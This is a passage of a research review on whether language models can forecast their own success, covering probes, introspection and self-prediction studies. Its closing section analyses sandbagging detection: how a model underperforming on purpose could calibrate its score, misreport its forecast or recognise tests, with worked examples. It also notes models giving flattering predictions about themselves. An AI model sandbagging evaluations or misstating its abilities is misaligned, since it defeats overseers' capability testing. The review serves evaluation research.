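Lugoloobi and colleagues had each model attempt every problem several times, and compared their probes with two predictors that use only the question's text. One uses the question's length in words, and the other uses counts of individual words, with rare words weighted more heavily. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe and both text predictors were tested on whether the most common of five answers would be right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, AUROC was 0.85 for the probe, 0.76 for weighted word counts and 0.68 for question length. On GSM8K, it was 0.78 for the probe, 0.57 for weighted word counts and 0.59 for question length.

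The advantage was smaller on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where success meant solving the problem in at least one of five attempts. The probe scored 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 0.84 for word counts. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, word counts did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81).

To compare difficulty for models with difficulty for people, the researchers used problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, which have difficulty scores based on students' results. They trained some probes to predict those scores and others to predict the model's success rate. The table gives rank correlations between the probes' predictions and the true values for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and for gpt-oss-20b at three reasoning levels.

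| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, medium | gpt-oss-20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, word counts | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success rate, length | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

A model's activations thus predict a problem's difficulty for people better than they predict the model's own success rate. For gpt-oss-20b, noise in the success rates exaggerates the difference, because they came from only five attempts per problem. Noise can't explain much of the difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which made 50 attempts per problem.

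At every reasoning level, the probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's own results still predicted its failures better than the students' scores did. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. These findings are direct evidence against using human difficulty tags as labels for a model's chance of success.

### Longer reasoning

According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the activations. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's average AUROC in mathematics fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high reasoning, while the model's accuracy rose. Results on the separate test sets are more mixed.

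| Test set | Problems | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The published average covers MATH, GSM8K and AIME. At high reasoning, the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC there depends on where those two ranked. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The steady decline on AMC is better evidence because that set has nearly 3,000 problems, but there was no decline on MATH.

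The same two problems explain why replacing the linear probe with a small neural network seemed to recover much of the accuracy lost at high reasoning. The network's reported AUROC averaged 0.76, but that average included 0.86 on AIME, and the network scored lower than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

A probe would plausibly lose some accuracy when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, because more of the outcome then depends on steps that come after the probe's reading.

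### Choosing a model for each question

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to route each problem to one of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the distilled DeepSeek model, or gpt-oss-20b at one of its three reasoning levels. Their rule picks the option with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

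| Method | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning, every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning, every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Random choice for each problem | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Choice by probe | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Choice with perfect knowledge of the results | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Most of the saving doesn't require a probe. Running gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning on every problem cost slightly less than using the router and was 0.7 percentage points less accurate. On GSM8K, the router was no more accurate than Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone and cost slightly more.

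The router was more useful on AIME 2025, where the options differ widely in ability. It matched the best option's score of 93.3% at a cost of $1.13 instead of $1.74, while medium reasoning scored 83.3%. But this test has only 30 problems. The researchers also reported results for a range of λ values, so someone who had to choose λ beforehand might save less.

### Whether the model uses the signal

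The experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues support the conclusion that a probe can predict a language model's success from its activations. This is weaker than their claim that models "internally encode estimates of their own success". The probe might read information that the model never uses and can't report, just as a blood test can predict an illness the patient doesn't know about.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could decode information from a model's activations that the model couldn't report. They altered the activations while the model read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). Even before training, when the weights were random,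 the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A random network hasn't learned to use this information, so being able to decode it doesn't show that the model uses it. By the end of pretraining, the model's own answers were 89.6% correct, so a model may later learn to report a signal that it can't report at first.

A model's stated confidence also often predicts its success less well than its activations do. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the word that fits a definition. Signals computed from the models before any output distinguished failures from successes, but stated confidence did no better than chance. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". It recognised the right word among four options, and produced it in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u". But after Xia and colleagues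 rejected its answer, it said it didn't know the word.

Evidence also suggests that models use some internal signal of confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They computed the difference between the model's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then steered the model by adding or subtracting this difference while it processed new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

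The experiment shows that the direction affects abstention, but not that it represents the chance of success. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a strong preference for some answer over abstaining, so the direction partly represented the choice to abstain. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the direction didn't contrast right answers with wrong ones. Activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Any information they contained about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

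*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a sharper separation in Gemma 4. The direction that predicted whether the model would answer or abstain was almost at right angles to the direction that predicted whether its answer was correct (cosine −0.01). A probe could therefore predict success well in this model even if the decision to answer depended on something else.

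### Control tests

Before asking whether a model uses a signal, researchers need to rule out that the probe created it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on labels that it could only memorise. A probe's selectivity is how much more accurate it is on the real labels than on these control labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter version that shuffles the labels only within groups, so that each group keeps its success rate. Shuffling within trivia topics would show whether a probe predicts success on individual questions or only recognises easy topics.

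A second control predicts success from the text of the question, as the comparisons with text predictors and word counts did. A third uses a probe trained on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that such a probe usually did about as well as one trained on the model's own activations. On trivia questions where the two models' results differed, using the model's own activations improved AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034, but in mathematics it had no consistent advantage.

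Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) cites earlier work on this problem. Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can detect properties a model doesn't need for its task, and Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses information by removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

To test whether a model uses information about its chance of success when deciding to abstain, researchers would first learn a direction that predicts verified outcomes from activations recorded before the model answers. They would then push the activations along this direction while keeping the question the same, and measure how often the model abstains. They would repeat the test with pushes of the same size in random directions, since any large disturbance might make a model abstain more. They would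 also remove the learned direction from the activations. If the model still abstained mostly on the questions it was likely to fail, it must have been relying on something else.

A test of reporting would use the same interventions but measure the probability the model states. If the stated probability changed but abstention didn't, the model could report the signal but would not be using it to decide whether to answer. Both tests also need to measure accuracy, because steering might change the model's actual chance of success. If steering made the model less accurate, a lower stated probability could be correct.

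Nobody seems to have run the full set of tests on a direction trained to predict success, and Ashuach and colleagues leave steering along theirs to future work. The closest result, described by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, is from Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions that distinguish people and things a model knows from those it doesn't. Steering along these directions made the model either refuse to answer or invent facts, which is good evidence that models use a signal of familiarity.

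## Whether models know their own limits or only which tasks are hard

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which is probably why a probe trained on another model's activations predicts a model's success about as well as one trained on its own. In Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A model could therefore forecast its own success fairly well just by judging how hard a question is for language models in general.

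Privileged self-knowledge is information a model has about itself that an outside predictor with the same behavioural data lacks. To test for it, researchers train two models, A and B, on the same record of A's behaviour, then have both predict what A will do on new inputs. If A's predictions are more accurate, A may be using information that isn't in the record. But A may just be the better predictor, so researchers also need to run the test on B's behaviour and check that B predicts it better than A does.

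### A high score from general difficulty

Suppose most models solve tasks 1 to 5 and fail tasks 6 to 10. A forecaster that uses only this pattern gives every model the same forecasts.

| | Tasks 1–5 | Tasks 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model A solves | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| Model B solves | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7 |

Model A has five successes and five failures, which makes 25 pairs of one success and one failure. The forecaster ranks 16 pairs correctly, ties on eight and gets one wrong. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 20 / 25 = 0.80. It also scores 0.80 for model B. But on tasks 1, 5, 6 and 7, where the two models' results differ, it scores 0.5 for both.

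Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that real forecasts look much like this. They asked 20 models to say, before trying each question, whether they could answer it. For each test set, they then asked one or two of the models 20 times per question and used the share of "yes" replies as the model's forecast. The table compares the AUROC of these forecasts with that of the average reply across all the models.

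| Test set and model | Model's own forecasts | All models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Factual questions, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific code, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The average of many models' predictions about their own success is a better guide to whether Claude 3 Haiku will answer a factual question correctly than Claude 3 Haiku's own prediction. This alone doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because averaging also cancels individual models' errors. Moran and Whiting tested self-knowledge more directly by taking questions where one model predicted it would succeed and another predicted it would fail, and checking which did better. On factual questions, the rank correlation was only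 0.037, and it disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy.

The correlation remained on MATH, but only between reasoning models and ordinary ones. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before saying whether they could, so those replies were not advance estimates.

### Predicting one's own answers

The test for privileged self-knowledge comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, first released in October 2024. It concerns what a model will answer, not whether the answer will be correct:

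1. Record a model's answers to many prompts, and extract a simple property of each, such as its second character or whether it chose the more wealth-seeking of two options.
2. Fine-tune the model to state this property when it sees the prompt, without writing any reasoning.
3. Fine-tune a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.
4. Test both on six datasets that neither saw in training.

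Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The advantage of self-prediction was much smaller for GPT-3.5, at 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This data included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised how it used to answer should have kept predicting the old answers.

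One proposed explanation is that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would also explain why the models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which depends on a long stretch of text. The training also did not consistently help on tests of self-knowledge less similar to the training tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

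These limits matter for advance estimates because a model may be able to compute a one-word answer internally, but whether a long proof will succeed depends on thousands of tokens it hasn't written. The closest early evidence about predicting success comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who made a similar comparison between models when they trained P(IK). Binder and colleagues describe this as some evidence that a model is better calibrated about its own knowledge than a second model trained on the same data.

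### Later tests of the same advantage

Other researchers have looked for a self-prediction advantage elsewhere, often without finding one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's answers tracked its own sentence probabilities no better than those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a later result by Song and colleagues, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than other models' temperatures.

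In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how editing a prompt would affect their behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". After training, the models predicted new cases better than before. The improvement alone isn't evidence of privileged self-knowledge, because a different model trained on the same records might have improved as much, and Karvonen and colleagues don't present it as introspection.

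Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result in *Me, Myself, and π*. They gave models with no special training tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own response. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02).

Naphade and colleagues also studied how such an ability could arise from ordinary training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. Although they never trained it on questions about itself, it tended to give the word it had learned to produce when they asked, "What will my first word likely be?"

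The model could predict its first word correctly without inspecting itself, by ignoring the question and beginning its usual response. It also improved at predicting its second word, which is harder to explain this way, although the researchers had restricted its output to the 50 possible words. Another model with the same training would probably learn the same associations, so the experiment explains how self-predictions can arise but doesn't show that the model has privileged access to itself.

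### Which kinds of visual task are hard

A model's knowledge of its limits can also include which kinds of task it is bad at. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) studied this in 27 open and six proprietary models that process images. Each model saw a description and two examples of a kind of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, and predicted how many of 100 new questions it would get right.

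The open models predicted 84% accuracy on average but got 72% right. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated themselves, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted 18 points below its actual accuracy. When Kim and Moon compared kinds of task in pairs, the open models predicted lower accuracy on the harder kind only 52% of the time, whereas the average accuracy of the other models was lower on it 94% of the time.

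They then fine-tuned three models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of tasks not included in the training. For comparison, they trained each model in the same way to predict the accuracy of a different model with similar overall accuracy but different strengths.

In the table below, the excess is the average prediction minus the model's actual accuracy, in percentage points. The next column gives the share of pairs in which the model correctly chose the kind of task it would do better on. The last column gives the same share for only the pairs in which the model did better on the kind of task that the other models, on average, did worse on.

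| Model and training | Excess | All pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | +15.6 | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, own accuracy | +2.3 | 53% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, another model's accuracy | −7.5 | 61% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B, untrained | +12.8 | 57% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-31B, own accuracy | −0.9 | 48% | 39% |
| Gemma-4-31B, another model's accuracy | −9.1 | 63% | 38% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, untrained | +14.8 | 50% | 57% |
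| GLM-4.6V-Flash, own accuracy | +0.2 | 68% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, another model's accuracy | +7.6 | 52% | 60% |

Each model learned its overall accuracy when trained on its own results. Models trained on another model's results learned that model's accuracy instead, so Qwen and Gemma underestimated their own after training on results from GLM, which is weaker.

The reversed pairs are the hardest test. Suppose most models are better at counting than at reading charts, but one model is better at reading charts. A forecast for that model based only on general difficulty will wrongly pick counting. Predictions based on the other models' average score 0% on such pairs by construction, so a model needs information about itself to do reliably better than chance.

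None of the three models clearly learned more about its particular weaknesses from its own record than from another model's. On these pairs, training on their own accuracy gave 42%, 39% and 63%, and training on another model's gave 47%, 38% and 60%. Models mostly agree about which tasks are hard, so reversed pairs are uncommon and these percentages are probably imprecise.

The training was still useful. Kim and Moon simulated handing off the hardest kinds of task to a stronger system and scored the order of the handoffs, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The three models' average score rose from 0.10 to 0.59 after training on their own accuracy, and to 0.49 after training on another model's. The average accuracy of other models was a better guide to which tasks to hand off than either kind of training.

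Some information about a model's own weaknesses did appear once it started answering. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probability it gave to its own answers. They then removed the part of this average that other models' accuracy could explain. The remainder had a correlation of 0.26 with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, compared with 0.12 for its stated predictions. Another model's answer probabilities had essentially no correlation with them (−0.01). The remainder could help a company choose a model after a short trial, but it isn't an advance estimate, because the model must first attempt some questions.

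### Three kinds of self-prediction training

*Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour are specific to themselves. Models that saw the exact test questions reached a correlation of 0.24 when asked about themselves and 0.28 when asked about "capable AI agents in general", so the result did not depend on asking them about themselves. The average of other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35.

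How much these results reveal about self-knowledge depends on how much of the variation in a model's accuracy is specific to that model. On exam questions grouped by subject, only about 4% of the measurable variation was. Other models' average accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's own, so even perfect self-knowledge could have added little. On some agent tests, up to 97% of the variation was specific to the model, and self-predictions were still weak. However, the models saw only the start of each task, and predicting a long interaction from its start is difficult for any forecaster.

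The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. Models predicted less harmful behaviour and higher exam scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The study also fine-tuned models on three sets of data about their own behaviour:

| Training set | What the model sees | What it learns to state |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Several example questions of one kind | How often it would answer "yes" in 100 such questions |
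| Residual | Several example questions of one kind | How many more or fewer times than a typical model it would answer "yes" |
| Property | One prompt | A property of its next response, as in Binder's test |

The rate set taught models to predict how strongly they favour answering "yes" regardless of content. On new categories of questions, the correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All four models also got better at predicting their own demographic bias, even after a correction for the fact that their behaviour had become more typical and so easier to predict. They did not consistently improve at predicting their exam accuracy.

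The residual set contained only what distinguishes a model from others, so a model could not infer the labels from general knowledge about AI models. Training on this set also improved predictions of the tendency to say "yes", from 0.47 to 0.84 for Llama 3.3 70B. Which other predictions improved depended on the model. Gemma got better at predicting its demographic bias, and DeepSeek got better at predicting how often it would give in to a user's mistaken objection.

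The property set reproduced Binder's result. Llama's accuracy at predicting its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the models' descriptions of how they generally behave hardly improved. Average correlations rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

*Strangers to Themselves* suggests an explanation for this split. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain much of what it is about to say, and fine-tuning can teach it to report this. But no single set of activations contains how often the model says "yes" across hundreds of prompts, so the model can only memorise that rate. If this is right, a model should learn to predict its success by self-inspection more easily for a short factual question than for a day-long programming task.

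Training a model on its own record can also make the record out of date, because training changes its behavior. Fine-tuning on the rate set shifted Llama's tendency to say "yes" by 0.27 on average, so Llama had partly learned to describe how it behaved before fine-tuning. Gemma's tendency shifted by only 0.05.

### Testing self-knowledge through choices

A model can describe itself plausibly without using any information about its internal state, so Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models with two games that depend on their choices instead of their statements.

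In the Delegate Game, a model sees a series of hard questions and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The model first sees how the teammate did on 50 other questions, to judge how good the teammate is. A model that knows its limits should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

Ackerman tested whether a model's decision to answer a question was related to whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. He controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the topic, the question's length and, for some models, the model's own guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many of the 17 models showed a significant relationship, and newer models generally did better, but the partial correlation never exceeded about 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more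 accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

Ackerman's controls for topic, length and human difficulty don't fully separate self-knowledge from knowledge of general difficulty, because they don't account for whether other models got each question right. A model could produce the same results by recognising from other clues that a question is hard for language models in general.

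The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model sees a question from the earlier test, with its previous answer removed, and is told that the answer was wrong. To succeed, it must work out what it would have answered and choose something else. Changing the wording can also change the answer, so Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the earlier answer was "lost in transmission".

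Many models changed their answers more often than in the neutral version, but at best about half as often as they should have. They could have done this without anticipating their answers, by picking at random, choosing implausible options or making their choices more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on both question sets. For example, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the games, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it chose its original second choice 73% of the time.

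If models simulate themselves, they should find a first answer easiest to anticipate and avoid when they were confident in it, but they changed their answers more often when they had been unsure. Perhaps confident models still rated their first answers as likely to be correct. The game also measures whether a model can predict what it would answer, which is different from predicting whether that answer would be correct.

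### What the positive and sceptical readings explain

The positive reading is that models have some access to their own computations that outsiders lack. This would explain why Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model could, and why GPT-4o's predictions changed along with its behaviour. It also fits the GPT models' results in the Second Chance Game and the small model-specific signal that probes detect on factual questions.

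The sceptical reading is that models mostly know which tasks are hard for language models and how AI assistants tend to behave. This explains why other models' forecasts work as well as a model's own, and why the vision models learned as much about their weaknesses from training on another model's accuracy as from training on their own. It doesn't by itself explain Binder's result, where the outside model had the same training data but still did worse.

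Sceptics can accept that result but dispute what it means. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires more than privileged access. They say a model must also represent its internal states as internal states, and that it can run its usual computation and report a property of the result without doing so. They also found that some apparent introspection doesn't involve privileged access. In one earlier experiment, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted them just as well.

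Someone deciding whether to give a model a task needs to know what simulation can predict, but not whether an accurate forecast comes from simulation or introspection. Most of the evidence fits a limited advantage: a model can predict what it is about to say, but not the result of long work or its average performance across many tasks. The grammar result is an exception, because a model computes a sentence's probability as it reads it, yet its judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

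Predicting which tasks are generally hard is still useful for delegation, and learning a model's overall success rate requires data on its own outcomes. But a higher AUROC after training doesn't show that a model has learned its own limits. A developer can test this by training a second model on the first model's outcomes and comparing how well the two predict those outcomes on tasks that some models solve and others fail.

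## Using self-prediction to detect sandbagging

*Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that fake good behaviour, notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because testers must compare a model's score with its true capability, which may be unknown. The model's own forecast might provide an estimate of that capability, and a score far below the forecast would then suggest that the model had held back.

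This inference rests on four premises:

- The forecast is accurate, so an honest model would score close to it.
- The forecast is honest.
- The gap is larger than the usual error of such forecasts.
- Nothing innocent, such as a broken tool, explains the low score.

No published study seems to have tried the method on models known to be sandbagging, but there is evidence about each premise.

### What the forecast describes

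Even a perfectly accurate forecast can fail to reveal sandbagging. If a model fails on purpose during a test, an accurate forecast of its success rate on that test will also be low. The forecast will exceed the result only if it describes what the model can do when it tries.

Suppose a model can solve 70% of certain hacking tasks but solves only 30% when it recognises a test. If a developer collects outcome labels during tests, a predictor trained on them learns to predict 30%, even though every label is a verified outcome. The model then scores 30%, so comparing its score with the prediction doesn't reveal the sandbagging. A probe trained on the same outcomes would have the same fault, even though it reads activations and doesn't depend on the model's honesty. To avoid this, the developer needs labels from attempts in which the model was trying, but checking that requires some other way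 to detect sandbagging.

The developer could instead train the predictor on harmless tasks, where the model has no obvious reason to underperform, and use it to forecast results on dangerous ones. The forecasts would have to stay accurate on an unfamiliar kind of task, and in Kadavath and colleagues' tests such forecasts often were not. Inaccurate forecasts would hide sandbagging if they were too low and produce false alarms if they were too high.

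### Ordinary error

Models often do much worse than they forecast without any sign of sandbagging. The gap was 51 points on the open conjectures and 13 to 38 points on one set of terminal tasks.

Deliberate underperformance can be smaller than this. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge correctly, but only 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to sandbag. This 16-point drop would be hard to distinguish from ordinary overconfidence.

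A tester can subtract a model's usual overconfidence from its forecast, but some error will remain. Suppose that for honest models this error follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the tester sets the alarm to flag 5% of them. The table shows how many sandbagging models the alarm would catch if their forecasts were honest.

| Standard deviation of the remaining errors | Gap that raises the alarm | Caught if the score is 25 points below ability | Caught if the score is 10 points below ability |
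|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 points | 80% | 26% |
| 3 points | 5 points | nearly 100% | 95% |

Even when the alarm catches most sandbagging models, about half of the models it flags can be honest. If five models in 100 sandbag by 25 points and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the alarm flags four of the five, along with about five of the 95 honest models.

A longer test would not help much. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by only 1.6 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how overconfident this model is on this kind of task.

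### Reasons to lower the forecast

A model that underperforms to appear harmless has the same reason to forecast a low score. Testers can't avoid this problem by asking the model directly whether it sandbags, because even ordinary models answer unreliably. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked 11 questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to do it. Llama 3.3 70B made three false admissions, including that it had been trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six.

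The tester could ask for the forecast in an ordinary conversation, before mentioning a test or its consequences. But models often recognise tests. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Even a casual question about a dangerous skill may also reveal its purpose.

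A probe might detect an estimate that the model doesn't report, but nobody seems to have checked whether such a probe stays accurate while the model is sandbagging.

### Innocent causes

Refusals can produce a large gap between a model's predicted and actual scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and 90.0% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete safe answers as correct. The adjusted score is an upper limit, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong if it had tried to answer them fully. If the model had forecast its score from its knowledge alone, safety training could have caused up to 27 points of the gap.

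Technical problems can also lower a score without lowering the forecast. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) left a noughts-and-crosses test out of the results for two of its models because many attempts ran out of time and the scores could depend on the computer used. A tight token limit or a faulty answer key can have the same effect.

Testers can rule out some of these causes by running a trusted model with the same tools and limits. If the trusted model also scores well below its known ability, the test itself is probably the cause. This check is less useful for refusals, because models differ in what they refuse.

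### Landing below the target

In July 2025, Barkan and colleagues described another way self-prediction could reveal sandbagging. An overconfident model that aims for a reduced score will tend to undershoot it, because it fails some questions on purpose and others it expected to get right.

Suppose a model can solve 50% of the questions on a test but believes it can solve 80%, and it wants to score 40%. It calculates that it should make an honest attempt at half the questions, because half of 80% is 40%. But it solves only half of those it attempts honestly, so it scores 25%. In general,

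score = true ability × target / believed ability

and here 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25.

Barkan and colleagues applied this reasoning to their BigCodeBench forecasts and results. They imagined a regulation that restricts any model scoring above GPT-4.1, so that stronger models would aim for GPT-4.1's score, and an alarm for any model scoring below Llama Scout, the weakest model they had tested. They then calculated what each model would score if it relied on its own forecasts, both when it had access to the whole test in advance and when it saw only one question at a time. In both cases, every model's calculated score was well below the alarm threshold. Claude Opus 4, for example, did worse than both GPT-4o-mini and Llama Scout.

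In a second simulation, each model aimed for 70% of its own true score. Newer and more capable Claude models tended to get closer to the target, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In these simulations, the models gave forecasts and attempted the tasks normally, and the researchers calculated the effects of sandbagging afterward. They conclude that sandbagging by current models would be easy to detect, but this holds only for a model that plans its score from its own stated forecasts. A model that had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers would reach a believable score without estimating its own ability.

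The tester also needs some reason to expect a higher score. A result of 25% could come from a model that was aiming for 40%, but it could also be the honest score of a weak model. The simulated alarm avoided this problem because the researchers already knew that every model they tested could do at least as well as Llama Scout.

Undershooting also requires questions the model can't answer. If its true ability is 100%, it can't be overconfident, and the formula gives a score equal to the target. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work by van der Weij and colleagues in which models hit reduced targets fairly accurately on questions they could otherwise answer perfectly. Barkan's team therefore recommends including very difficult questions in regulators' tests.

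### What better forecasts change

The two signals respond differently when a model deliberately misreports its forecast. The model in the example above can solve 50% of the problems, but its internal estimate is 80%.

| Model | Forecast | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Sandbagging, states what it believes | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| Sandbagging, states its target | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

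If the sandbagging model forecasts its target score, the gap between its forecast and its score is smaller than the honest model's, so an alarm based on that gap would be more likely to flag the honest model. The sandbagging model scores 25% whichever forecast it gives, so it can underperform without forecasting honestly.

Now suppose training makes the model's belief about its ability more accurate. Its true ability is still 50% and its target is still 40%.

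| Believed ability | Honest model's gap | Sandbagging score | Distance below the target | Gap if the sandbagging model states what it believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 points | 25% | 15 points | 55 points |
| 65% | 15 points | 31% | 9 points | 34 points |
| 50% | 0 | 40% | 0 | 10 points |

A sandbagging model no longer undershoots its target score when it accurately predicts how well it can do. The gap between its honest forecast and its actual score shrinks from 55 points to 10, but becomes better evidence of sandbagging. A gap of 55 is only moderately suspicious when honest models can be 30 or 50 points overconfident. If testers knew that honest models' gaps were always close to zero, a gap of 10 would be strong evidence. Training models to predict their own success therefore helps testers who can obtain honest forecasts, but it also helps sandbagging models reach the scores they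 want.

A sandbagging model can hit its target if it has an accurate belief about its overall success rate, even if it doesn't know which questions it can answer. Barkan and colleagues point out that in their simulations, hitting the target depends on calibration rather than discrimination. Kim and Moon's training of vision models showed that an accurate belief about the overall success rate is the easiest part of self-prediction to teach.

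A model might correct its forecasts without special training. Barkan and colleagues warn that future training data will probably include research showing that models are overconfident. A model could also learn its success rate from feedback during the test, or from a person who wants it to sandbag. Barkan and colleagues suggest giving models as little of this information as possible during evaluations that have regulatory consequences.

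### The auditing game

The most thorough public test of sandbagging detection is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A blue team, which did not know how many were sandbagging, had to work out which ones were and on which tasks.

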